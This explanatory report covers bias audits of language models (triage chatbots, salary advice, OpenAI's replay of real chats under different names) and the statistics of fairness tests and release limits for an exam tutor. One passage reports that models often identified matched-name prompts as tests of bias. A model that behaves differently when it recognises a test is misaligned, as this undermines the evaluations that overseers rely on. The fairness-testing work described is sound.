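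*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, comes closer to what a consumer would ask. They gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 case descriptions and asked it to choose among monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

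The test forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that people don't use health chatbots this way. Their objection concerns the missed emergencies, but it also limits what the result shows about race and sex, since a gap between groups might appear in the questions a chatbot asks or the warnings it adds.

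The chatbot was also much more likely to give less urgent advice when somebody in the case played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). That odds ratio would raise a 9% chance of a less urgent recommendation to about 54%. A group whose members tend to play down their pain could therefore get worse advice even if the model ignored every label. Testing with matched prompts that differ only in the label would not detect this.

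In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how models' medical advice changed when they edited the style and format of patients' messages but not the clinical content. The edits included adding typos and extra white space, removing gender markers, and making the language uncertain, dramatic or informal (Zewe, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*). The models became 7–9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem themselves (Medical Economics, *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*). The advice also differed by patients' gender and by the gender the model inferred.

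Advice can reasonably vary somewhat with a message's style, because a doctor may learn something from an anxious message. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the wording or the patient's gender changed but the clinical content didn't. Clinicians' answers to the same edited messages are a better standard for judging models than a rule that the advice must never change.

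### Salary advice

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus what salary to request for a job in Denver. Each message began with a statement such as "I am a female", then gave the field and level of the job. They collected 30 answers for each combination and compared the salaries in pairs, for example women with men or refugees with expatriates. Of 400 comparisons, 111 showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% level. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men, and tended to suggest lower salaries to refugees than to expatriates. When the researchers combined several traits, 35 of 40 comparisons significantly favoured a male Asian expatriate over a female Hispanic refugee.

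The same four models showed almost no gap on exam questions. Sorokovikova and colleagues gave them 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and only 2 of 720 comparisons remained significant after correction. The exam and salary results are hard to compare directly, because the exam prompt told the model that it was itself a woman or a refugee, while the salary prompt said that the user was. Each exam comparison also used only 100 questions, each answered once. The results show that an exam test with an assigned persona is a poor substitute for testing advice, but they don't show that exam answers are equally accurate for all groups of users. Claude Opus did lose accuracy in the earlier biography experiments, where the identity belonged to the user.

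In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) repeated the salary test with newer models and far more answers. In the main experiment, they signalled gender through first names and pronouns and kept the job and qualifications the same. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered 20,000 times. All four recommended higher salaries to men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, so the average of $5,820 is a poor guide to any one model. The experiment doesn't show what a name alone would do, because it also used pronouns. These state gender fairly directly, although the researchers call both signals implicit.

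The models also ranked 25 employment terms a candidate could negotiate. They placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and help with relocation higher for men. The odds of a higher ranking for remote work were 2.32 times as large for women as for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with a breadwinner and which with a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to prioritise it for women (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.71).

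Women may, on average, care more about flexible work, but Born and colleagues object to applying that average to candidates who have said nothing about their preferences. One can make a similar objection to simplifying lessons for a whole group. Born and colleagues also cite research in which the difference between men's and women's preferences shrank once people saw how much pay they would lose in the long term by taking a family-friendly job. An adviser could explain that trade-off to everyone.

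The lower salary targets are harder to defend, because the jobs and qualifications were the same. But a higher target isn't always better, since an unrealistic demand might put an employer off, and the researchers didn't measure what candidates went on to earn. Official pay statistics could provide a partial check on the advice. If the typical salary for a job is $120,000 and a model tells men to ask for $125,000 and women to ask for $110,000, the advice to women is further from the typical salary.

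A test that asks models about workers in general could miss the gap. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examines fictional profiles of workers in 41 occupations, in which salary varied mostly with occupation rather than gender. The models differ from those in the advice tests, but the result is a reason not to use invented profiles to check advice to users.

### What made gaps visible

Four of these experiments allow a comparison of different tests or measures on the same models:

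| Experiment | Little or no gap, or a smaller one | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adamczyk and colleagues | Cases with average grades | Cases with only an income label |
| Tessler and colleagues | Cases with clearer diagnostic detail | Ambiguous cases |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Exam questions | Salary advice |
| Born and colleagues | How often advice mentions standard benefits such as health insurance | How often it mentions extras such as childcare |

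In each case the gap was larger where the request left more for the model to guess. This can help testers choose prompts, but an open question won't always reveal a gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge job applications, credit files and emergency cases in which only the names were changed. The models rated each person from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction.

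In their ranking test, the models ranked four applications equal every time when the applications were identical or differed only in a hobby. The models also usually identified such prompts as tests of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix applications of different quality to get any information from the rankings. Testers of advice should avoid this problem. Users ask for advice one at a time, so a test of a tutor doesn't need rankings.

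Names produced no clear gap in the pain audit or in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, but labels and pronouns produced gaps in the college and salary tests. The tasks and models also differed, so the use of names may not explain the different results. A tester who finds no gap using names should at least repeat a few requests with a stated identity before dropping that group from the tests.

The test plan for the exam-preparation tutor needs only a small addition to check whether differences between groups depend on how much detail the student gives. It already contains 30 requests for a study plan, each repeated with 20 different names. Teachers could keep each request as a single line and write a second version that adds the student's recent test scores and target grade. That adds 600 prompts, or 3,000 answers at five per prompt. Scorers would record the weekly hours, the difficulty of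 the practice material and the grade each plan aims for, and the company would compare the groups separately for each version.

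## Replaying real conversations under different names

Researchers wrote most of the requests in the experiments above. A company that runs a chatbot can instead take requests from its logs, have a model answer them again under different user names, and compare the answers. Eloundou and colleagues did this at OpenAI with six of its models: o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used names typical of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white).

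Real requests look very different from the prompts in much fairness research. The researchers mixed 18,900 test prompts about decisions such as loans and housing with 18,900 messages from ChatGPT users, then used a program to sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the two sources almost perfectly (99.7%). This is a reason not to assume that a model's biases are the same for both kinds of prompt, though it doesn't prove that they differ.

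### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. Take the first message of a stored chat.
2. Sort it into a task, such as "solve math problem" or "write cover letter".
3. Give the model a user name typical of one group and generate an answer, then do the same with a name typical of another group.
4. Remove the names from the answers and set refusals aside for separate analysis.
5. Have a judge model, in this case GPT-4o, rate or compare the answers.

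The researchers used only first messages because later ones depend on the chatbot's replies. A student who got a different first answer might have asked a different second question, so the rest of the stored chat might not fit the new answer.

To make the task list, the researchers had GPT-4o label a sample of 10,000 real messages, and chose nine domains from the 20 most frequent: art, business, education, employment, entertainment, health, law, technology and travel. GPT-4o grouped the requests in these domains into 66 common tasks, but about two-thirds of all messages fit none of these tasks. Ten of the tasks belong to education, including explaining a mathematical concept, solving a physics problem and checking grammar. None covers giving a hint, commenting on a worked answer or drawing up a study plan, which are three of the four uses in the test plan for the exam-preparation tutor.

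For gender, the researchers used 15 very common American names for women and 15 for men. For race, they used 40 names for each combination of race and gender. These include Gregg and Jamaal, so the study tests nearly the same case as the two students in the opening example. The researchers compared races using names of the same gender.

The models received the name through ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, where users can describe themselves. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers removed the few messages that already revealed the user's name, gender or race. To protect privacy, they had GPT-4o process the private chats and report only totals and short descriptions. People who checked the judge's work saw examples from the public collections LMSYS and WildChat.

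### The net stereotype score

One of the study's three measures is how often the difference between two answers matches a harmful stereotype. The judge sees a request and two answers, but not which group received which answer. It decides whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would.

Eloundou and colleagues illustrate the score with the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested education projects 5% of the time and engineering projects 95% of the time. For Ashley, the shares were 48% and 52%. If a tester draws one answer for each user at random, the four possible pairs have these probabilities:

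| | Ashley gets education | Ashley gets engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony gets education | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Anthony gets engineering | 45.6% | 49.4% |

In 45.6% of pairs, Ashley gets an education answer and Anthony gets an engineering one, which matches the stereotype. In 2.6%, the answers are reversed. As with Greg and Jamal, the net score is the first rate minus the second, which equals the difference between the two users' shares of education answers (48% − 5%). The score for this request would be 43% if the judge counted every mixed pair as harmful, and lower if it counted only some of them.

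The study's overall score is the average over all requests, so a small average can hide a large effect on a few of them. If one request in 430 behaved like this one and names had no effect on the rest, the average would be 0.1%. A small change in wording can also remove the effect. Eloundou and colleagues found that Ashley and Anthony got the same mix of answers when "some" replaced "5" in the request, so a tester who happened to write that version would have missed the difference.

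### Checking the judge

At first the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group. It labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups, even though the same difference can't be a stereotype in both directions. Hiding the groups fixed this, but the researchers also had to replace names in the answers with a placeholder, because an answer that addressed "Ashley" revealed the group and brought the false alarms back.

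GPT-4o also favoured one position over the other, whichever answer was there. To correct for this, the researchers asked every question twice, with the answers in opposite orders. For each of the three possible verdicts, they took the lower of the two probabilities GPT-4o assigned, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

Suppose GPT-4o first gives a probability of 0.70 to "stereotype", 0.10 to "reverse stereotype" and 0.20 to "neither". When the answers are swapped, it gives the same verdicts 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25. The lower values for each verdict are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20, which become 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 after rescaling, so "neither" is the most likely verdict. With a simple average, "stereotype" would have been the most likely, at 0.43, even though GPT-4o gave it only 0.15 in the second order.

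The researchers then compared the judge's ratings with people's. For gender and for each racial comparison, about 40 crowd workers, half from each of the two groups being compared, rated each of roughly 50 pairs of answers. The table gives the correlation between each judge's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The percentage in brackets is the share of pairs on which the two ratings agreed in direction.

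| Judge | Gender | Asian and white | Black and white | Hispanic and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 (90%) | 0.75 (68%) | 0.67 (74%) | 0.34 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 (88%) | 0.77 (62%) | 0.59 (44%) | 0.34 (42%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 (87%) | 0.77 (68%) | 0.66 (46%) | 0.69 (58%) |

GPT-4o's ratings are close to people's on gender but not on the comparison of Hispanic and white names. Llama's correlation with people's ratings for Hispanic names was twice as high as GPT-4o's, so Eloundou and colleagues' statement that judges from other companies did not agree substantially better with people holds for gender but not for Hispanic names. These figures are uncertain because they rest on only about 50 pairs, but a developer could reasonably choose different judges for different groups, or use several and examine where they disagree.

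Agreement with crowd workers doesn't settle what counts as harmful. The workers came from 48 countries, and people who know a group's history might notice problems the workers missed, as the health equity experts did in the Google study of medical answers. The absolute rate of stereotypes also depends on how readily the judge calls a difference harmful, so comparisons between tasks or models under the same judge are more informative than the rate itself.

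### Where stereotypes appeared

For random English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in every model. It was much higher for some tasks, especially writing a story, where the model has the most freedom. Rap songs, business plans and career advice were also among the tasks with the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, had a rate above 2% on stories. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

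Chance doesn't explain these results, because stereotyped and reversed pairs would be equally common if names had no effect. In GPT-4o mini, the reversed rate was about a tenth of the stereotyped rate across the 66 tasks.

The judge, GPT-4o, found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender in most domains, though not in travel. It agreed less closely with people on race, so the difference may partly reflect which stereotypes it can detect. Gender stereotypes were most common with white names and least common with Asian ones.

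The researchers also compared four of the models with earlier versions of themselves, from before reinforcement learning. This is a late stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. They chose 18 tasks that had shown some bias, plus a random sample of chats, and fitted a line relating each model's stereotype ratings before and after. The slope gives roughly the share of the earlier rating that remained:

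| Model | Share that remained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.31 | 69% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.37 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 92% |

Before reinforcement learning, for example, GPT-4o mini answered the request "What is 44:4" by telling Melissa that it was a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. The later training removed the stereotype by making the model answer the question, which suggests that some of the reduction in stereotypes is a side effect of better answers. Eloundou and colleagues note that other measures taken late in training may also have contributed.

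A developer can use the same comparison to find which training stage introduces or removes a difference. But the result concerns stereotypes, and reinforcement learning may not reduce quality gaps in the same way. If the people whose preferences guide training like warm, simple answers for some users, training could reward the same treatment that gave Jamal a worse answer.

### Differences that nobody thought to look for

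The study's second measure can find differences that the tester hasn't named in advance. The judge sees seven requests at a time, each with a pair of answers, one for a user from each group, but its instructions present the answers as coming from two chatbots, Model A and Model B. It lists differences that occur more than once, using at most six words for each. After many rounds, it merges similar entries and turns them into questions such as "Which model uses simpler language?" It then answers each question for every pair, and the researchers keep the differences that remain significant after correcting for the number of questions.

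In 100,000 chats with GPT-4o mini, the judge found that women's names led to simpler explanations in 53% of cases and men's names in 47%. Men's names more often led to technical terms and to more elaboration of each point in a list, also by about 53% to 47%. Some differences for particular tasks resemble problems with tutoring:

| Task | More common with women's names | More common with men's names |
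|---|---|---|
| Career advice | A friendlier tone (53.5%) | Advice on long-term planning (51.7%) |
| Performance reviews | A simpler format (51.3%) | More direct suggestions for improvement (51.6%) |
| Debugging code | A simpler explanation or partial code (50.9%) | Extra steps for checking the code (50.7%) |

These effects are small. The evidence for them is also weaker than the evidence for gender stereotypes, because the judge's ratings of features such as simple language matched human ratings poorly. Testers can still easily draw hypotheses from the list. For example, a tester who saw the result for debugging could take a few hundred programming exercises, list the checks that a good answer to each should include, and count how many appear in the answers each group receives.

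### What the quality result says about tutoring

For the remaining measure, GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random requests, including those outside the task list. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on overall quality, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness, tone and politeness, engagement, and ethical considerations. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between women's and men's names and by at most 0.15% between racial groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

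OpenAI summarised this as ChatGPT giving "equally high-quality answers" whatever the gender or racial associations of the name. The data make a large, general gap unlikely for GPT-4o mini. If half of all answers to women had been rated 0.2 points lower, their average rating would have fallen by 0.1 points, or about 2% of a 4.5 rating. That is far more than the difference observed.

But a gap confined to tutoring could easily have gone unnoticed. If explanations of maths make up 2% of chats, and those given to women are rated 0.2 points lower for completeness than those given to men, the women's average over all chats is only 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 points lower, which is less than 0.1% of 4.5. To detect such a gap, a developer has to report quality separately for each task, as the study did for stereotypes, and collect enough answers for each one.

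The criteria may also be too general. GPT-4o's instructions define completeness as covering everything the user asked about, and Jamal asked only for the values of k. The three friendly lines he received would therefore deserve full marks for completeness. They might even score higher than Greg's derivation on clarity and conciseness, since the instructions discourage unnecessary jargon and length. GPT-4o also rated accuracy without an answer key, so an error it didn't recognise would not have lowered the score.

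The study also did not check these quality ratings against human ratings. Its 13,000 human judgments concerned stereotypes and two features of the answers. Before relying on the judge, an education developer would need teachers to rate a sample of answers, ideally including some with a step removed. If the judge rates those answers as complete as the originals, it can't detect the gap in the opening example.

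The quality result and the Stanford study of essay feedback could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. The Stanford finding is summarised in the headline of WIA Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* (2026). The prompts in that study stated the student's gender and invited the model to personalise its feedback, and names alone had weaker effects there too.

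ChatGPT's instructions for using the name also differ from those of a typical tutor. The message that introduces a user's custom instructions tells the model that the profile is "not relevant to 99% of requests" and that it should acknowledge the profile only when the request directly relates to it. A tutor's instructions may instead tell the model to adapt every lesson to the student. A null result under ChatGPT's instructions doesn't show that the result would also be null under the tutor's.

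The study's main experiments used only names, but a tutoring profile may also state the student's income, disability or first language. OpenAI acknowledges that information other than names probably affects how fairly ChatGPT treats users. A small additional experiment replaced names with statements such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." and compared the answers with those for a user who mentioned only Canada. It also covered non-binary, Hindu, Jewish and Muslim users, and users with a hearing or visual impairment.

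Stating that the user was a woman produced the most stereotypes. The two disability profiles generally had small effects, but both had larger effects in career advice, and visual impairment also did in creative prompts. Across 12 tasks, the results for stated women followed almost the same pattern as those for women's names (a correlation of 0.98). Eloundou and colleagues write that stereotype ratings were lower with direct statements than with names. Their chart suggests the opposite, because its scale runs to 0.25% for names and 0.7% for direct statements. If the chart is right, a test using only names understates the effect of a stated profile. The experiment measured stereotypes, so it doesn't show how a stated disability affects the quality of an explanation.

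### Using the method for a tutor

Outsiders can't repeat the study on OpenAI's private chats, so they can't check whether a particular kind of request accounts for the averages. They can apply the method to the public collections, which overlapped considerably with the private chats when the researchers mapped both by similarity. The public chats are a less certain guide to tutoring in particular. Outsiders also can't reproduce ChatGPT's memory exactly through OpenAI's API, but they can simulate custom instructions, and names placed there gave similar results.

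A tutoring company is in a better position, because it has its own logs, instructions and student records. It could take first messages from its trial, sort them by the four uses in its test plan, and generate answers with the full profile its product would supply, changing one profile item at a time. These messages would include vague questions, questions with missing diagrams, and half-finished attempts that teachers might not think to write. They would complement the teachers' 120 requests, which have the advantage of known mistakes and lists of required steps.

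The company could also test later messages by keeping a stored conversation fixed up to the student's fifth message, changing the name or profile, and regenerating only the next answer. Both versions would contain the same earlier explanations, so the comparison would miss any gap that builds up because the tutor treated the students differently from the start. It would still test how the tutor responds when a student who is stuck asks for help again, which a test of first messages does not cover.

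## Telling a real gap from chance and setting a limit for release

Suppose a language model used as an exam tutor answers 90% of questions correctly for group A and 88% for group B. Before release, the company needs to know whether the two-point gap is real or due to chance, and whether a gap of that size is acceptable. The number of test questions it needs to tell a real gap from chance depends largely on whether both groups get the same ones.

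### How many questions a test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if it exists. Testers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that works equally well for two groups of users. In its simplest form, the number of questions is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × V / δ²,

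where δ is the gap to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two groups' scores on a question. The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

If each group gets different questions, V is the sum of the two groups' variances, 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1956. The test then needs 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.02², or about 3,840 questions per group.

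Matched prompts need far fewer, because most questions are easy or hard for the model whoever asks. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Right for B | Wrong for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for A | 86% | 4% | 90% |
| Wrong for A | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Total | 88% | 12% | 100% |

The model errs only for B on 4% of questions and only for A on 2%. V is now 0.04 + 0.02 − (0.04 − 0.02)² = 0.0596, which gives about 1,170 questions. A common refinement uses the variance without a gap, 0.06, for the false-alarm part of the formula:

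n = (1.960√0.06 + 0.842√0.0596)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,175.

The matched test therefore takes 2,350 answers instead of 7,680. In both designs, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many questions.

McNemar's test, the standard way to analyse matched right-or-wrong answers, uses only the questions on which the two groups' results differ. Out of 1,175 questions, the model might get 47 wrong only for group B and 24 wrong only for group A. The z-score is then (47 − 24) / √(47 + 24) = 2.7, above the 1.96 threshold. Comparing the two groups' totals without matching the questions would give a z-score of only 1.5 for the same answers.

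Testers have to record which answers belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, kept the result for each question but did not link the results across conditions, which ruled out McNemar's test.

### Why questions, names and runs need separate treatment

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Asking each question repeatedly reduces only the first kind. When a test uses names to signal users' groups, the choice of names adds a third source of variation.

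In the pain-treatment audit, for example, the model gemma3 12B rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. The average difference was 0.133 points for one white male name, Greg Baker, and 0.010 for the other, Todd Walsh, so most of the apparent group difference came from the name Greg Baker. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the age and popularity of a name influenced models' choices more than race did.

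For a balanced test, the following formula combines the three sources:

SE² = ω²/n + 2τ²/m + 2σ²/(nmK).

SE is the standard error of the gap, n is the number of requests, m is the number of names per group, and K is the number of answers per prompt. ω is the spread of the true gap across requests, τ is the spread between names within a group, and σ² is the average variance between repeated answers. A test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 2.8 standard errors.

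The test plan for the exam-preparation tutor has 120 requests, five names per group and five answers per prompt. If ω is 5 percentage points, τ is 1 point and σ² is 0.05, the plan can detect a gap of about 2.7 points between two groups of names. The company could double the number of answers in three ways:

| Change | Smallest gap with 80% power |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 points |
| 10 answers per prompt instead of 5 | 2.5 points |
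| 240 requests instead of 120 | 2.3 points |
| 10 names per group instead of 5 | 2.1 points |

Even with unlimited repeats, the smallest gap the plan could detect would be 2.2 points. For a single use, such as giving hints, the plan has only 30 requests and can detect gaps of about 4.5 points or more. The assumed values are invented, so a company should estimate its own from a small trial. The calculation also slightly understates the smallest detectable gaps, because five names give only a rough estimate of the spread between names.

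Treating the 3,000 answers in each group as 3,000 separate questions would make the test look more precise than it is. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Setting the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) to zero is not a good way to reduce noise. Miller warns that it can change the average score as well as the spread. In the earlier example, Greg gets the full derivation 70% of the time and Jamal 55%. If the model always gave each student the more likely answer, both would always get the derivation, and the test would miss a gap that still exists in the product.

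Random variation can account for most of an apparent effect. In the pain audit, one model, ministral-3 14B, made different decisions about a strong opioid in 17.1% of pairs of answers to an identical prompt, and in 18.8% of pairs when the patient's stated identity differed.

### The danger of many comparisons

If a company runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no true gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tutor's test plan covers four uses and several groups and signals, so it includes well over 20 comparisons.

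One solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the tests declare real. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no true gap. With eight comparisons and a target rate of 5%, the threshold at each rank is the rank times 0.05/8:

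| Rank | Comparison | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feedback, by race | 0.001 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | Hints, by gender | 0.014 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | Explanations, by race | 0.017 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | Study plans, by gender | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 5 | Hints, by race | 0.041 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | Feedback, by gender | 0.120 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | Explanations, by gender | 0.350 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | Study plans, by race | 0.740 | 0.05 |

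The tester finds the last row whose p-value is at or below its threshold, here the third, and declares that gap and every gap above it real. The second gap counts as real even though its p-value is above its own threshold. Without correction, five gaps would have counted as real. Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would keep only the first.

The result also depends on which comparisons are corrected together. In the pain audit, none of the 25 comparisons with a p-value below 0.05 remained significant after correction over the whole list of 1,386, but six did when the researchers applied Holm's method separately to each set of seven. All six showed a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients than for white men. A company could hide a real gap by adding hundreds of comparisons that nobody expects to matter, so it should write down the list before it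 sees any results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, applies either correction to every comparison it runs.

Missing a real gap may harm students more than a false alarm harms the company. The company could therefore take every comparison with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 and repeat it on new questions. A false alarm has about a 5% chance of falling below 0.05 again.

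### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

If the company tests 1,175 matched questions and the model errs only for A on 3% of them and only for B on another 3%, the observed gap is zero. The 95% interval is 0 ± 1.96 × √(0.06/1,175), so the true gap could still be about 1.4 points in either direction. With 200 questions it could be 3.4 points, so a company could avoid detecting a real gap by running a small test.

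Published studies sometimes overstate non-significant results. Gupta and colleagues describe effects of caste and race on explanations as "absent" after correction, but such a result shows only that they did not detect any. In very large tests, researchers can make the opposite error and treat a trivial effect as important. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 matched trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant.

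Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The company first sets a limit, say 2 points, and then has to show that the gap is smaller. It runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +2 points and one against a gap of −2. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% interval that lies entirely within the limit:

| Matched questions | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Within 2 points? |
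|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,175 | 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 | No | Yes |
| 1,175 | 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 | No | Not shown |
| 1,175 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Yes | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |

The model in the second row would pass an ordinary significance test but fail this one. The company could collect more answers to resolve this if it planned to do so in advance. If the true gap is zero, a test with 80% power needs about 1,285 matched questions to show that the gap is below 2 points, and about 5,140 to show that it is below 1 point.

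The company has to set the limit before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose one that its model already meets. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls a bound calculated from the data an "exclusion bound", which rules out larger effects but doesn't show that the remaining ones are too small to matter.

Vohra and Ravikiran set their limits beforehand, based on the size of the gaps published in an earlier study. For rankings of job applicants, they could rule out a penalty as large as the published one. For loans and emergency cases, their test wasn't sensitive enough, so they report a penalty of that size as neither detected nor excluded. They also added gaps of known size to the data to check that their analysis would recover them. A tutoring company could do the same by deleting a required step from some of the answers to one group.

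*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* shows how much a test's result can depend on the chosen limit. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. For the share of patients offered an opioid, 229 of 238 differences were within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5.

### How to set the limit

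It is unclear whether any developer, standards body or regulator has published a numerical limit for quality gaps in a chatbot's answers, but one has been published for another kind of AI product. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, most of whom work at Resemble AI, tested the company's detector of AI-generated voices in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026). They required the 99% interval for the difference in accuracy between two groups to lie within 2 points. The detector met this limit for gender, age and region.

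They defend the 2-point limit as stricter than those in three clinical trials, which ranged from 3.5 to 12 points. But the detector is wrong on only 1.7% of recordings overall, so the limit is larger than its entire error rate. The detector passed even though its error rate was over 70% higher for speakers from the western United States (2.3%) than for those from the east (1.3%). The intervals also treat recordings of the same sentence as independent, which may make them too narrow.

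A better-known limit is the four-fifths rule, from American hiring guidelines issued in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. This would be far too loose for tutoring, because accuracy could fall from 90% for one group to 72% for another without breaking the rule. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes a hiring study in which the ratio was too imprecise to support strong conclusions, while matched applications revealed differences of a few percentage points.

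A tutoring company has to justify its own limit on the gap in error rates, preferably by the effect on students. If the model answers 10% of group A's questions wrong and 12% of group B's, a student who asks 500 questions before an exam gets 50 wrong answers in group A and 60 in group B. If each group asks a million questions a week, group B gets 20,000 more wrong answers a week than group A. The harm to each student doesn't depend on the number of users, but a larger company does more total harm with the same gap and can more easily afford a test precise enough for a strict limit.

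Averaging the differences between groups can hide how far the worst-off group is behind. If accuracy is 90% for four groups and 84% for a fifth, the overall average is 88.8% and the groups differ from it by an average of 1.9 points. That average difference would meet a 2-point limit, although the fifth group is 4.8 points below the overall average. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) calls the largest difference from the overall average the max-gap. The max-gap seems a better basis for a release limit, because equal accuracy among the other four groups does not help the fifth.

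Chance inflates the largest gap. With 20 groups, 200 unrelated questions for each and no true differences, the worst group will typically score more than 4 points below the average. A better rule is to require every group's interval to lie within the limit. This rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single failure blocks release. However, it requires more questions, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons has only a 35% chance of passing them all.

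Rare but severe failures, such as mocking a student's English, need a separate limit because they barely affect an average. If a tester sees none in 3,000 independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the upper 95% bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers). The 3,000 answers in the tutor's test plan come from only 120 requests, so they are not fully independent and the uncertainty is greater. Testers can also look for these failures with prompts chosen to provoke them, and the company should investigate every case found.

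The gap among human professionals is a useful comparison for a model's gap, but a poor limit for release. The pain audit cites an emergency-department study in which 60% of women and 67% of men with similar pain scores received pain relief. A model with a 3-point gap would improve on that care. However, a single model can repeat the same mistake with every patient or student, and a known gap among human professionals does not justify accepting one that a developer could fix.

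### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the company changes the tutor, tests it on 1,175 new matched questions, and finds that the gap has fallen from 2 points to 0.5. The 90% interval is about −0.7 to 1.7, so the tutor now meets the 2-point limit. This doesn't prove that the fix worked, because the standard error of the change between the two tests is about 1 point, and a fall of 1.5 points could be chance. The company also picked this gap because it was large, and gaps picked for their size tend to shrink in a second test even if nobody changes anything. To judge the fix, the company should run the old and new versions on the same new questions.

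The company also has to count how many times it runs the test. A model whose true gap is exactly 2 points has a 5% chance of passing any one test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. It should check each group's accuracy too, because lowering group A's accuracy to 88% would close the gap without helping anyone in group B.

Two obvious fixes are to hide the user's identity from the model and to instruct the model to ignore it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* compares them on three models with 18 stated identities. In the hiding method, one program finds identity terms in the question, a language model judges whether each is needed for the answer, and another rewrites the question without those that aren't. The table shows how much each fix changed the average difference in performance between identities:

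| Task | Instruction to ignore identity | Removing irrelevant identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about misconceptions | −11% | −77% |
| Hard exam questions | −73% | −89% |
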